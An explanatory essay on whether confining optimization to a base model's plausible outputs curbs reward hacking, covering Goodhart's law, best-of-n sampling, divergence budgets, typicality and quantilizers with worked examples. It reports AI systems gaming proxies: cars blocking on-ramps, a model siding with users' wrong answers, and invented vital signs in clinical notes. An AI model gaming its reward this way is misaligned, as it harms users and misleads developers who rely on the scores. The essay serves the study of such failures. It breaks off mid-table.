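# Does confining optimization to a base model's plausible outputs limit reward hacking?

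## The question, with a three-answer example

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score with outputs that its designers would consider bad. It happens because designers can rarely measure exactly what they want. They measure something close to it, such as a rating from a model trained on human preferences or the share of software tests a program passes, and then search or train for outputs that score highly. One proposed safeguard limits the search to outputs that an ordinary, less optimized model would plausibly have produced. How much this helps depends on what "plausible" means and how common the bad outputs were before optimization.

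The ordinary model is called the base model. In most of the research it is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. For any prompt, the base model has a distribution of outputs, written p0, in which one answer may come up in half of all draws and another once in a million. The measurable score is called the proxy score, and how well an output does what the designers want is called its true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checkers as the sources developers use to build proxies. It also notes that reward hacking rarely looks like a collapse in task performance, because the optimized model's outputs still impress the evaluator even though they don't meet the goal behind the evaluation.

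The base model can supply a threshold for "bad". In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a score a proxy only if it correlates with true quality on the behaviour of the base policy (a policy is any rule for choosing outputs or actions). Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for that proxy has lower true quality than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Cars trained to maximize it blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps at a standstill.

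### Two ways for a proxy to fail

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a system breaks the link between measure and goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure. The other two, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection by score, and they matter most for a search among a model's outputs.

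Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the score equals true quality plus random noise. An output with a very high score probably has high quality, but probably also has noise in its favour, so on average its quality is lower than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts by height alone. The team gets better players than it would by drafting at random, but not as good as their height suggests. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, each additional point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average. The shortfall is harmless because more selection still increases quality.

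Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection pushes into unusual regions where the observed relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases well and extreme cases badly, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some boundary, as when an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. If longer answers are always better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher at lengths where the extra text no longer helps.

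The two mechanisms have different effects. Under bell-curve noise alone, true quality can only rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, a pattern they named overoptimization, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. However, whether random error is harmless depends on the tail of its distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, depending on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, optimizing too far may be merely useless for the goal or harmful to it.

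Confining a search to plausible outputs mainly helps with the extremal kind, in which the proxy breaks down in a region because nobody had observed it. The search can in principle stay out of such a region. Confinement doesn't remove ordinary noise, which is as present among common outputs as among rare ones.

### The hope in three premises

Demski and Garrabrant state that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leads away from the typical. An early proposal for acting on this idea was the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring few percent of a base distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other deadly disease. But if the base distribution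 consists of things a human might do, a quantilizer is less likely to choose that strategy, because it is bizarre under that distribution. The announcement also warns that everything depends on how one specifies the base distribution.

Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The proxy is accurate on what the base model usually produces.
2. Hacks, meaning outputs with a high proxy score and low true quality, are unusual under the base model.
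3. A search that the base model confines will therefore stay away from the hacks.

Good evidence suggests that proxies are accurate on usual behaviour, at least on average. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated with true quality under the base policy in all five settings they checked, including the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator and the training of a language model on a learned reward. But a proxy can be accurate on average and still give badly wrong scores to a small share of outputs, and the effect on a search depends on how large those errors are and which outputs have them. The relevant test is how much quality an optimized model loses when its reward model has a known error under the base distribution.

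If "accurate" meant accurate on every usual output, hacks would have to be rare. Since developers can only check accuracy on average, the rarity of hacks is a separate claim that has to be tested on the base model's own samples. The claim mostly held in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the hacking policies usually ended up in situations that the base policy was very unlikely to reach. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. The claim is less safe for a model trained on text in which people flatter, bluff and cut corners, and the tests that count against it are those in which the base model already produces the hack often.

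The step from "hacks are rare" to "the search is safe" is the weakest of the three, because "confined" can describe very different procedures. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The base model wrote every candidate, yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with best-of-n as well as with reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely). The natural test is to widen the search step by step while keeping the base model fixed.

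### Three answers

A very small example can show the premises holding and failing. The economist Joshua Gans uses it in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) to illustrate how training on human feedback can amplify errors in the reward. The base model has only three possible answers to a prompt. Each has a true quality and a spurious score for features that impress the evaluator without making the answer better. The proxy score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

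| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B (mediocre) | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C (the hack) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A single draw from the base model has an expected true quality of 0.743. The proxy looks excellent on such draws. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, and it correctly ranks A above B, the two answers that together make up 98 percent of the output. Its only mistake is to score C, the worst answer, 0.02 higher than A.

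Gans uses the optimization rule that standard preference training approximates. The rule multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its proxy score divided by a parameter λ, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large λ keeps the probabilities near the base model's. As λ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to C and true quality falls to 0.4. C's proxy score is only slightly higher than A's, so λ has to drop to about 0.006 before C is as likely as A.

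Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the answers, so a lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a lead of 20. It returns C whenever C is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
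| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

True quality peaks at four draws, when the mediocre answer B has almost disappeared and C is still a small risk. From the fifth draw on, there is little left to gain from avoiding B, and each extra draw mostly adds another chance of finding C. This is overoptimization, though the system remains better than the base model for a while. From nineteen draws on, the system is worse than a single unselected draw, which is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that column would see no warning.

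Both premises about the proxy and the hack hold here, but the search still fails because an output that makes up 2 percent of the distribution, though unusual in a single draw, is almost certain to appear in a few hundred.

A probability floor confines the search more strictly. Suppose the rule allows only answers with a base-model probability of at least 0.05. This excludes C, and A has the highest proxy score of the remaining answers, so the search returns A, with a true quality of 0.9, however hard it optimizes. The floor does not use any information about which answer is the hack, so it would also exclude an excellent answer with a base probability of 0.02. The rule is also harder to apply to real language models, because nearly every complete answer longer than a few words has a tiny probability. Practical truncation rules apply to single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead.

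Hacks about this rare occur with real models. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The model could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and a judge model rewarded agreement with the user. The base model chose the wrong answer on 3.1 percent of the questions. Optimization against the judge, by the same exponential rule that Gans uses, raised this to 37.7 percent, even though the rule penalizes moving away from the base model. Correcting the judge on answers drawn from the base model barely helped, because about 97 percent of those answers were correct and the judge's error did not show on them. After 256 draws, the optimized model still chose the wrong answer on more than 33 percent of the questions.

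Their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. A model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and the judge scored the notes for completeness, giving credit for recorded vital signs. The researchers had the judge's instructions revised using eight labelled notes from the base model, then trained against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes came instead from a distribution designed to include outputs that optimization might favour, the share was 1.0 percent and quality was 0.658. A stronger language model rated quality instead of physicians, so "true quality" in this experiment is also a proxy.

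In all these cases the hack started out rare. If the base model had instead learned it from its training text, the three answers might have probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, with the same scores as before. The correlation between proxy and true quality falls to about 0.24, which is still positive, so the score still counts as a proxy under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. Expected quality is 0.68 with one draw, 0.67 with two, 0.60 with four and 0.40 with a hundred. All three answers clear the floor of 0.05, so a full search among the permitted answers returns C.

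A floor of 0.25 would work in this case, but only someone who already knew how common the hack was would have a reason to choose it. No floor helps if the hack is more common than the good answer. If A and C swap their original probabilities, so that the good answer has 0.02 and the hack 0.49, the floor of 0.05 removes the good answer. The search then returns the hack, which has a quality of 0.4, while a single draw from the base model averages 0.51.

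## Four meanings of "plausible under the base model"

The probability floor in the three-answer example is one way to define "plausible". Work on reward hacking uses at least three others, and these definitions permit very different behaviour. In the table, y is a complete output, p0(y) is its probability under the base model, and p(y) is its probability under the optimized policy.

| Constraint | Condition on the optimized policy |
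|---|---|
| Support | p(y) > 0 only where p0(y) > 0 |
| Probability floor ε | p(y) > 0 only where p0(y) ≥ ε |
| Likelihood-ratio cap M | p(y) ≤ M × p0(y) for every y |
| Divergence budget | an average of the ratio p(y)/p0(y), or of its logarithm, stays below a set value |

Support and the floor divide outputs into permitted and forbidden ones. A policy passes if it produces only permitted outputs, even if it always returns the same one. The cap and the budget allow every output the base model can produce but limit how much more often it can appear. Under a cap of 10, an answer that the base model gives 2 percent of the time can appear at most 20 percent of the time. The same tenfold limit applies to any group of outputs, so developers can use a cap without knowing which outputs are hacks.

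Researchers mostly use two kinds of budget. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, is the average of the natural logarithm of p(y)/p0(y) over the optimized policy's outputs. Most alignment methods try to maximize reward minus a multiple of this divergence, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Both are zero when the two policies are identical, but the chi-squared divergence gives large ratios much more weight. An output that has become a million times more likely counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average.

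The three-answer example, with base probabilities of 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for the hack C, shows the difference.

| Policy | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| A 40%, B 40%, C 20% | 10 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Always C | 50 | 3.91 | 49 |

A KL budget of 0.5 allows the policy that returns the hack a fifth of the time and excludes the policy that always returns the good answer, while a chi-squared budget of 1.5 allows only the second of these policies.

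### Why support excludes nothing

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a complete text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the marker that ends it. Every finite text therefore has a positive probability, whether it is a good answer, a hack or gibberish. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many common types of model these probabilities sum to one over all finite texts, so they form a distribution over whole outputs.

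Training pushes models to spread probability this widely. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution that gives a little probability to every word. If this description is right, a positive probability is not evidence that anyone would write the text.

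Limiting a search to the support of such a model excludes nothing. Support becomes a real restriction only if developers first set some probabilities to zero, as truncation rules do for unlikely tokens. The support condition is also the weakest of the four, because any finite cap or budget implies it. If the optimized policy gave any probability to an output that the base model could never produce, the likelihood ratio and both divergences would be infinite.

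### From a floor to a cap to a budget

A floor on the base probability implies a cap on the ratio p(y)/p0(y). If every output the policy returns has a base probability of at least ε, then the ratio is at most 1/ε, because p(y) cannot exceed one. The cap holds even for a policy that always returns the same output. In the three-answer example, the floor of 0.05 guarantees a cap of 20, and the policy that always returns A has a largest ratio of only 2.

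A cap on how much more likely an output can become does not set a floor on its base probability. Suppose the base model chooses evenly among a million outputs, and the optimized policy chooses evenly among the 100,000 with the highest proxy scores. No output has become more than ten times as likely, but each has a base probability of one in a million, so none would pass a floor of one in a thousand. The two rules are equivalent only for a policy that always returns the same output, because a cap of M then requires that output to have a base probability of at least 1/M.

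A cap also implies both budgets. If no ratio exceeds M, the average logarithm of the ratio cannot exceed ln M, and the average ratio minus one cannot exceed M − 1. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove a chain that connects all three quantities:

KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) ≤ ln(largest ratio)

They obtain it from a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter, called the order. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, and the three terms of the chain are the family members with orders one, two and infinity. When the policy draws from the base model and keeps only outputs in some set, all three terms equal the negative logarithm of the set's base probability. For example, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of the base distribution has a largest ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of ln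 10, or about 2.3 nats. The bound of ln M therefore cannot be tightened.

The reverse implications fail. Suppose a policy samples from the base model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one particular output whose base probability is 10⁻¹². That output becomes ten billion times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.22 nats, because the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 23 and the average weights it by one hundredth. However small the KL budget, a policy can stay within it and still exceed any given cap on the probability ratio if the output it favors is rare enough.

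The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 100 million, so any moderate chi-squared budget would rule it out. But a chi-squared budget does not imply a cap either. Raising an output's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ makes it a million times as likely but adds only about 1 to the chi-squared divergence. This output, though, still appears only once in a million draws. In general, if the chi-squared divergence is at most C, then p(y) is at most √((1 + C) × p0(y)), which goes to zero as the base probability does.

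### Long answers and the whole-output floor

A floor is close to useless for all but very short text, even though it implies all the other constraints. Suppose that the tokens of an ordinary answer average one nat of surprisal under the base model, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.37 per token. A typical 100-token answer then has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A floor that admits such answers guarantees only that no output is more than about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely as under the base model. Any policy that keeps returning the same ordinary 100-token answer comes close to that limit.

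Measurements of real models give values roughly near the round figure of one nat per token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many next tokens a model effectively chooses among at each step, which it calls the branching factor. The natural logarithm of this number is the average negative log-probability per token, in nats. The table converts some of the paper's results into the probability of a typical 100-token text.

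| Task and model | Branching factor | Nats per token | Typical 100-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, before any tuning | 4.05 | 1.40 | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| Stories, after preference training | 2.17 | 0.77 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Science exam questions, base model | 1.35 | 0.30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Science exam questions, reasoning model | 1.23 | 0.21 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The true probabilities are probably even lower, because Yang and colleagues removed the least likely tokens at each step before sampling. Even in the most predictable case, the cap is only about a billion for 100 tokens. Reasoning models write far more than that, and at a branching factor of 1.23, a 1,000-token text has a probability near 10⁻⁹⁰.

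A floor on the probability of the whole output mostly limits length. If ordinary answers average one nat per token, a floor of 10⁻²⁰ excludes those longer than about 46 tokens. The same floor allows a ten-token hack at four nats per token, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The hack passes only because it is short, even though its tokens are much less likely on average than those of the long answer.

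Caps on the probability ratio work better for long outputs, but only with some policies. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth keeps its ratio of 10 at any length because it spreads its choices over a huge number of texts. A separately trained model usually has no such limit. If it gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability just 10 percent higher than the base model does, the whole answer becomes about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as likely. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) consider it unlikely that a good policy keeps all its ratios below a fixed cap when outputs are long, unless the reward only distinguishes right from wrong. They therefore use measures that let a small share of the policy's outputs exceed the cap.

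### The likeliest text is often a bad one

If no fixed floor works for long text, another option is to favour the outputs with the highest base probability. Research on machine translation showed early on that these can be very poor. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation of a sentence. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

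They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8 percent of them, the model's most probable translation was empty. The share was 25.8 percent for their strongest model and close to 100 percent for sentences of more than 40 tokens. Ordinary approximate search returned no empty translations, because it never found the most probable output in those cases. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while those from exact search scored 2.1.

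Larger models had the same problem a few years later. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, to 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions. For two versions tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16 and 7.7 percent. Some of the other responses just repeated the prompt.

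A model's most probable output can be bad even if the model is well trained. Yoshida and colleagues describe a task with many equally good outputs, where some training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. With 20 good outputs, a bad one becomes the most probable only if more than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, in which case a bad fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. A model that learned this data perfectly would almost never produce a bad abstract when sampled, but a search for its most probable abstract would return one.

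For example, in one of their translations, of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model would produce an empty translation in about four of 10,000 draws. That is still more than five times as likely as the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Probability is spread across the many ways to translate the headline, but there is only one empty translation. When the researchers fixed the length of the translation, the most probable text was nearly always fluent, as long as the length allowed a full sentence. Choosing the most probable output therefore favours outputs with few variants, though high probability is not bad in itself.

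Reasoning models can fail in a related way, by repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models competition mathematics problems at low temperature, a setting at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters repeated the same passage at least 20 times in 76 percent of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion did so in 37 percent.

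Part of their explanation is again that when probability is split among many options, a single other option can become the most likely. Suppose that in the training data, the right next step in a proof has a probability of 0.7 and restating something earlier has 0.3. A model that cannot tell the right step from four alternatives gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating is then the most likely choice, and the model does it repeatedly. Sampling with more randomness mostly removed the loops.

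### Typical text

Information theory has a separate concept, typicality, for what a source usually produces. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is only about 7 × 10⁻²³, so in practice it never occurs. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8 percent.

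A sequence is typical if its negative log-probability per symbol is close to the source's entropy, the average of that quantity over the source's outputs. The coin's entropy is 0.67 nats per flip, so the all-heads sequence, at only 0.51, is not typical. As sequences get longer, the typical ones account for nearly all the probability. They also have roughly equal probabilities, so a source with an entropy of one nat per token has around e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³, typical texts of 100 tokens.

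The classical theorem assumes a source whose statistics stay the same over time, and language models don't meet that condition. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that does not need this assumption. They compare a text's average negative log-probability with the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model produced while writing it. As a text generated by the model itself gets longer, the two numbers converge. Their tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B agreed with this.

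Typical text is not always good. Some of the long samples in those tests were repetitive or ungrammatical but still met the condition, because the token distributions in a repetitive passage also have low entropy. Good text can also be atypical, and a filter that kept only typical outputs would remove it. For Llama, a magazine article by a human writer was clearly less probable than typical text, while passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, which the model had memorized, were more probable.

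The biased coin also shows how typicality differs from a limit on the likelihood ratio. In the table, a sequence is typical if its negative log-probability per flip is within 0.03 nats of the coin's entropy, which means it has between 53 and 67 heads.

| Policy | Base probability of its output | Typical? | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 100 heads | 7 × 10⁻²³ | No | 2 × 10²² |
| Always return one fixed sequence with 60 heads | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | Yes | 2 × 10²⁹ |
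| Flip 100 times, and start again until there are at least 70 heads | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ (for 70 heads) | No | 40 |

"High-probability", "typical" and "not much likelier than before" are thus three different requirements, and a policy can meet any one of them while failing the other two. For reward hacking, they differ most importantly in how they limit a rare kind of output that comes in many versions. Suppose that one in a million of the base model's 100-token answers is a hack, and that these hacks read like ordinary text token by token. Around 10³⁷ typical texts are hacks, and a search for the typical text with the highest proxy score could return one of them every time. With a likelihood-ratio cap of 10, at most one in 100,000 of the policy's answers would be a hack.

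## Quantilizers: the guarantee from a likelihood-ratio cap

A cap on how much likelier any output may become also limits the expected damage from errors in the proxy score. Jessica Taylor proved this in her 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers and found the best policy for a given cap. In her model, an output's true quality is U(y) − c(y), where U(y) is the proxy score and c(y) is a hidden cost that is never negative. The designers don't know which outputs carry this cost. They assume only that its average under the base distribution is small.

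A q-quantilizer ranks all outputs by proxy score and collects them from the top down until their base probabilities sum to q. It then draws one of these outputs in proportion to base probability. Each collected output therefore has probability p0(y)/q, except that the last one collected gets only the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the base model itself. As q approaches zero, it always returns the highest-scoring output the base model can produce.

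In the three-answer example, the hack C has the highest proxy score and a base probability of 0.02. The good answer A has the second-highest proxy score.

| q | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A quantilizer that keeps the top half of the base model's outputs (q = 0.5) removes nearly all the mediocre answers and only doubles the risk of the hack. With q below about 0.064, a quantilizer does worse than a single draw from the base model.

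A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but a quantilizer can work from samples instead. It draws N outputs from the base model, sorts them by proxy score and picks one at random from the best qN. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being returned, so the probability of returning any output y is at most N × p0(y)/(qN) = p0(y)/q, the same cap as in the exact version. This requires at least 1/q draws, so a q of 0.0001 requires at least 10,000 draws for each output returned.

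MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer could build a maximizer and hand it the task, since that is also good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if doing so is very unusual under the base distribution, however well the maximizer would score.

### Why the cap limits hidden cost

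The proof takes one line. No output is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer Q as under the base model, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (p0(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × E_p0[c]

The middle step requires c(y) to be non-negative so that replacing each probability with a larger value never reduces the sum. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base model's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The designers need to know only the base model's average cost, not how common large errors are.

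A looser cap gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the average hidden cost under the base model is k, and a policy makes some output y* M times as likely as the base model does. The designers can't rule out that y* has a cost of k/p0(y*) and every other output is harmless, in which case the policy's expected cost is M × k. The worst-case expected cost of any policy is therefore k times its largest likelihood ratio, and it is unbounded if the policy can return an output the base model never would.

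Among all policies that obey a cap of 1/q, the quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score. The cap limits the probability of each output y to p0(y)/q. A policy maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy is the quantilizer. A policy that gives a high-scoring output less than its limit could do at least as well by moving probability there from a lower-scoring output.

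Designers who know only k and want the highest guaranteed true quality should therefore use a quantilizer for some value of q. The true quality it guarantees is its expected proxy score minus k/q. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply Quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work, because staying close to a safe policy is already standard in preference training.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also reasons about the worst case, but assumes that designers know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, much as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their definition of a proxy. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with that correlation.

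### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose that the base model's proxy scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that one in a million of its outputs is a catastrophe that the proxy misses. Each catastrophe does hidden harm equal to 1,000 standard deviations of the proxy score, and no other output does any hidden harm. The base model's expected hidden harm is then only 0.001 standard deviations.

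| q | Chance of catastrophe, at most | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 | −6.04 |

Narrowing the search from the top tenth to the top ten-thousandth adds about 2.2 standard deviations of proxy score, but it multiplies the possible hidden harm by a thousand. The guarantee in this example is highest, at about 2.7, when q is near 0.0035. If q is one in a million or less, a catastrophe at the very top of the ranking would be certain.

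These probabilities are upper limits. The catastrophe is this likely only if its proxy score is high enough, and the quantilizer never returns it if it scores below the cutoff. But the outputs designers fear may be the highest-scoring ones, because a plan that ignores every unmeasured side effect can often score higher than one that does not.

The best q depends on how fast the proxy score rises towards the top of the ranking. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee, 1 − q/2 − k/q, is highest when q is the square root of 2k. If the average hidden cost k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed quality is 0.9, compared with 0.495 for the base model. If k is 0.5 or more, the guarantee is highest at q = 1, so the designers should sample from the base model without selection.

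### Choosing the fraction badly

The theorem guarantees only that some quantilizer has the best worst case. A particular q can still be far too large or too small, and the best one may not be much good. Take a base model with 10,000 equally likely outputs:

- 9,000 ordinary ones, with a proxy score and true quality of 0.5
- 990 good ones, with a proxy score and true quality of 0.9
- 10 hacks, with a proxy score of 1 and a true quality of 0

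The base model's expected true quality is 0.54. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 raises this only to 0.58, because 80 percent of its outputs are still ordinary. With q = 0.1, it returns no ordinary outputs, 1 percent of its outputs are hacks, and expected quality rises to 0.89. With q = 0.01, hacks make up 10 percent and expected quality falls to 0.81. With q = 0.001, it returns only hacks.

The search works in this example because the base model produces many outputs that are much better than average, and they outnumber the hacks. Without the 990 good outputs, every output with a high proxy score would be a hack, so any q below 1 would make hacks more common and lower true quality. The designers would then need a better proxy.

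An alternative design draws from the outputs whose proxy score is close to the maximum, regardless of their share of the base distribution. In the example, keeping everything within 10 percent of the top score includes both the good outputs and the hacks, and gives a quality of 0.89. This design excludes the mediocre outputs that a large q lets in. But keeping only outputs within 5 percent of the maximum leaves only hacks. Nobody can tell in advance how much base probability lies above a score threshold, so the design also has no fixed cap on the likelihood ratio.

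A ceiling on the proxy score helps when q is too small. If every score above 0.9 counts as 0.9, the good outputs and the hacks tie, and a quantilizer chooses among tied outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. Even with q = 0.001, it would return a hack only 1 percent of the time. The ceiling has to be low enough that many safe outputs reach it, which designers can sometimes arrange by giving the system an easy, harmless way to do the task.

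In the example, discarding the top 0.1 percent and sampling from just below it would work even better, because it would remove every hack. But this requires knowing where the hacks rank. Under Taylor's assumptions, which don't include that knowledge, discarding the top outputs lowers the proxy score without improving the worst case.

### When ordinary behaviour is not cheap

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected hidden cost to a multiple of the base model's, so it is of little use if the base model's cost is high or unknown. Rare catastrophes are hard to rule out by inspection. If developers examine 3,000 independent outputs of the base model and find no catastrophe, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise a rate of one in a thousand to one in ten. Developers would have to examine about three million outputs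 to show, with the same confidence, that the base model's rate is below one in a million.

The expected cost under the base model can be infinite. Suppose an output with hidden cost 2 comes up half the time, one with cost 4 a quarter of the time, one with cost 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each contributes 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and so is the bound on a quantilizer's expected cost. The cap still limits the probability of each event. A developer who can name the events that matter, such as deleting a customer's data, can use that limit without having to estimate a finite expected cost for everything that could go wrong.

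MIRI reports that quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a person's everyday choices may have large, unforeseen consequences that roughly cancel on average. The expected harm from the bad consequences alone is then enormous, and a quantilizer can multiply it by up to 1/q while losing the benefits that balanced it.

Taylor responds by proposing what she calls targeted-impact quantilization, in which designers specify a domain where the system should have little effect and leave it free to have large effects elsewhere. This could keep much of the benefit of optimization without multiplying harm in the protected domain. Designers still have to know which domain needs protection and assume that the base distribution is safe.

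### Hidden benefits

Taylor's result covers proxies that overrate outputs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines proxies that can also underrate them. In his setting, the robust reward problem, an agent receives an explicit reward U and a set of human demonstrations, and its performance is U plus an implicit reward I that it isn't told about. The implicit reward may be positive or negative, but its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher will demonstrate anything the instructions leave out.

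The policy with the best guarantee depends on the limits on I. In the table, b is a positive number, and "imitation" means sampling from the demonstrations.

| Possible values of I | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most b | A quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| At least −b | Plain optimization or imitation | The larger of max U − b and E_p0[U] − k |
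| No limits | Imitation | E_p0[U] − k |

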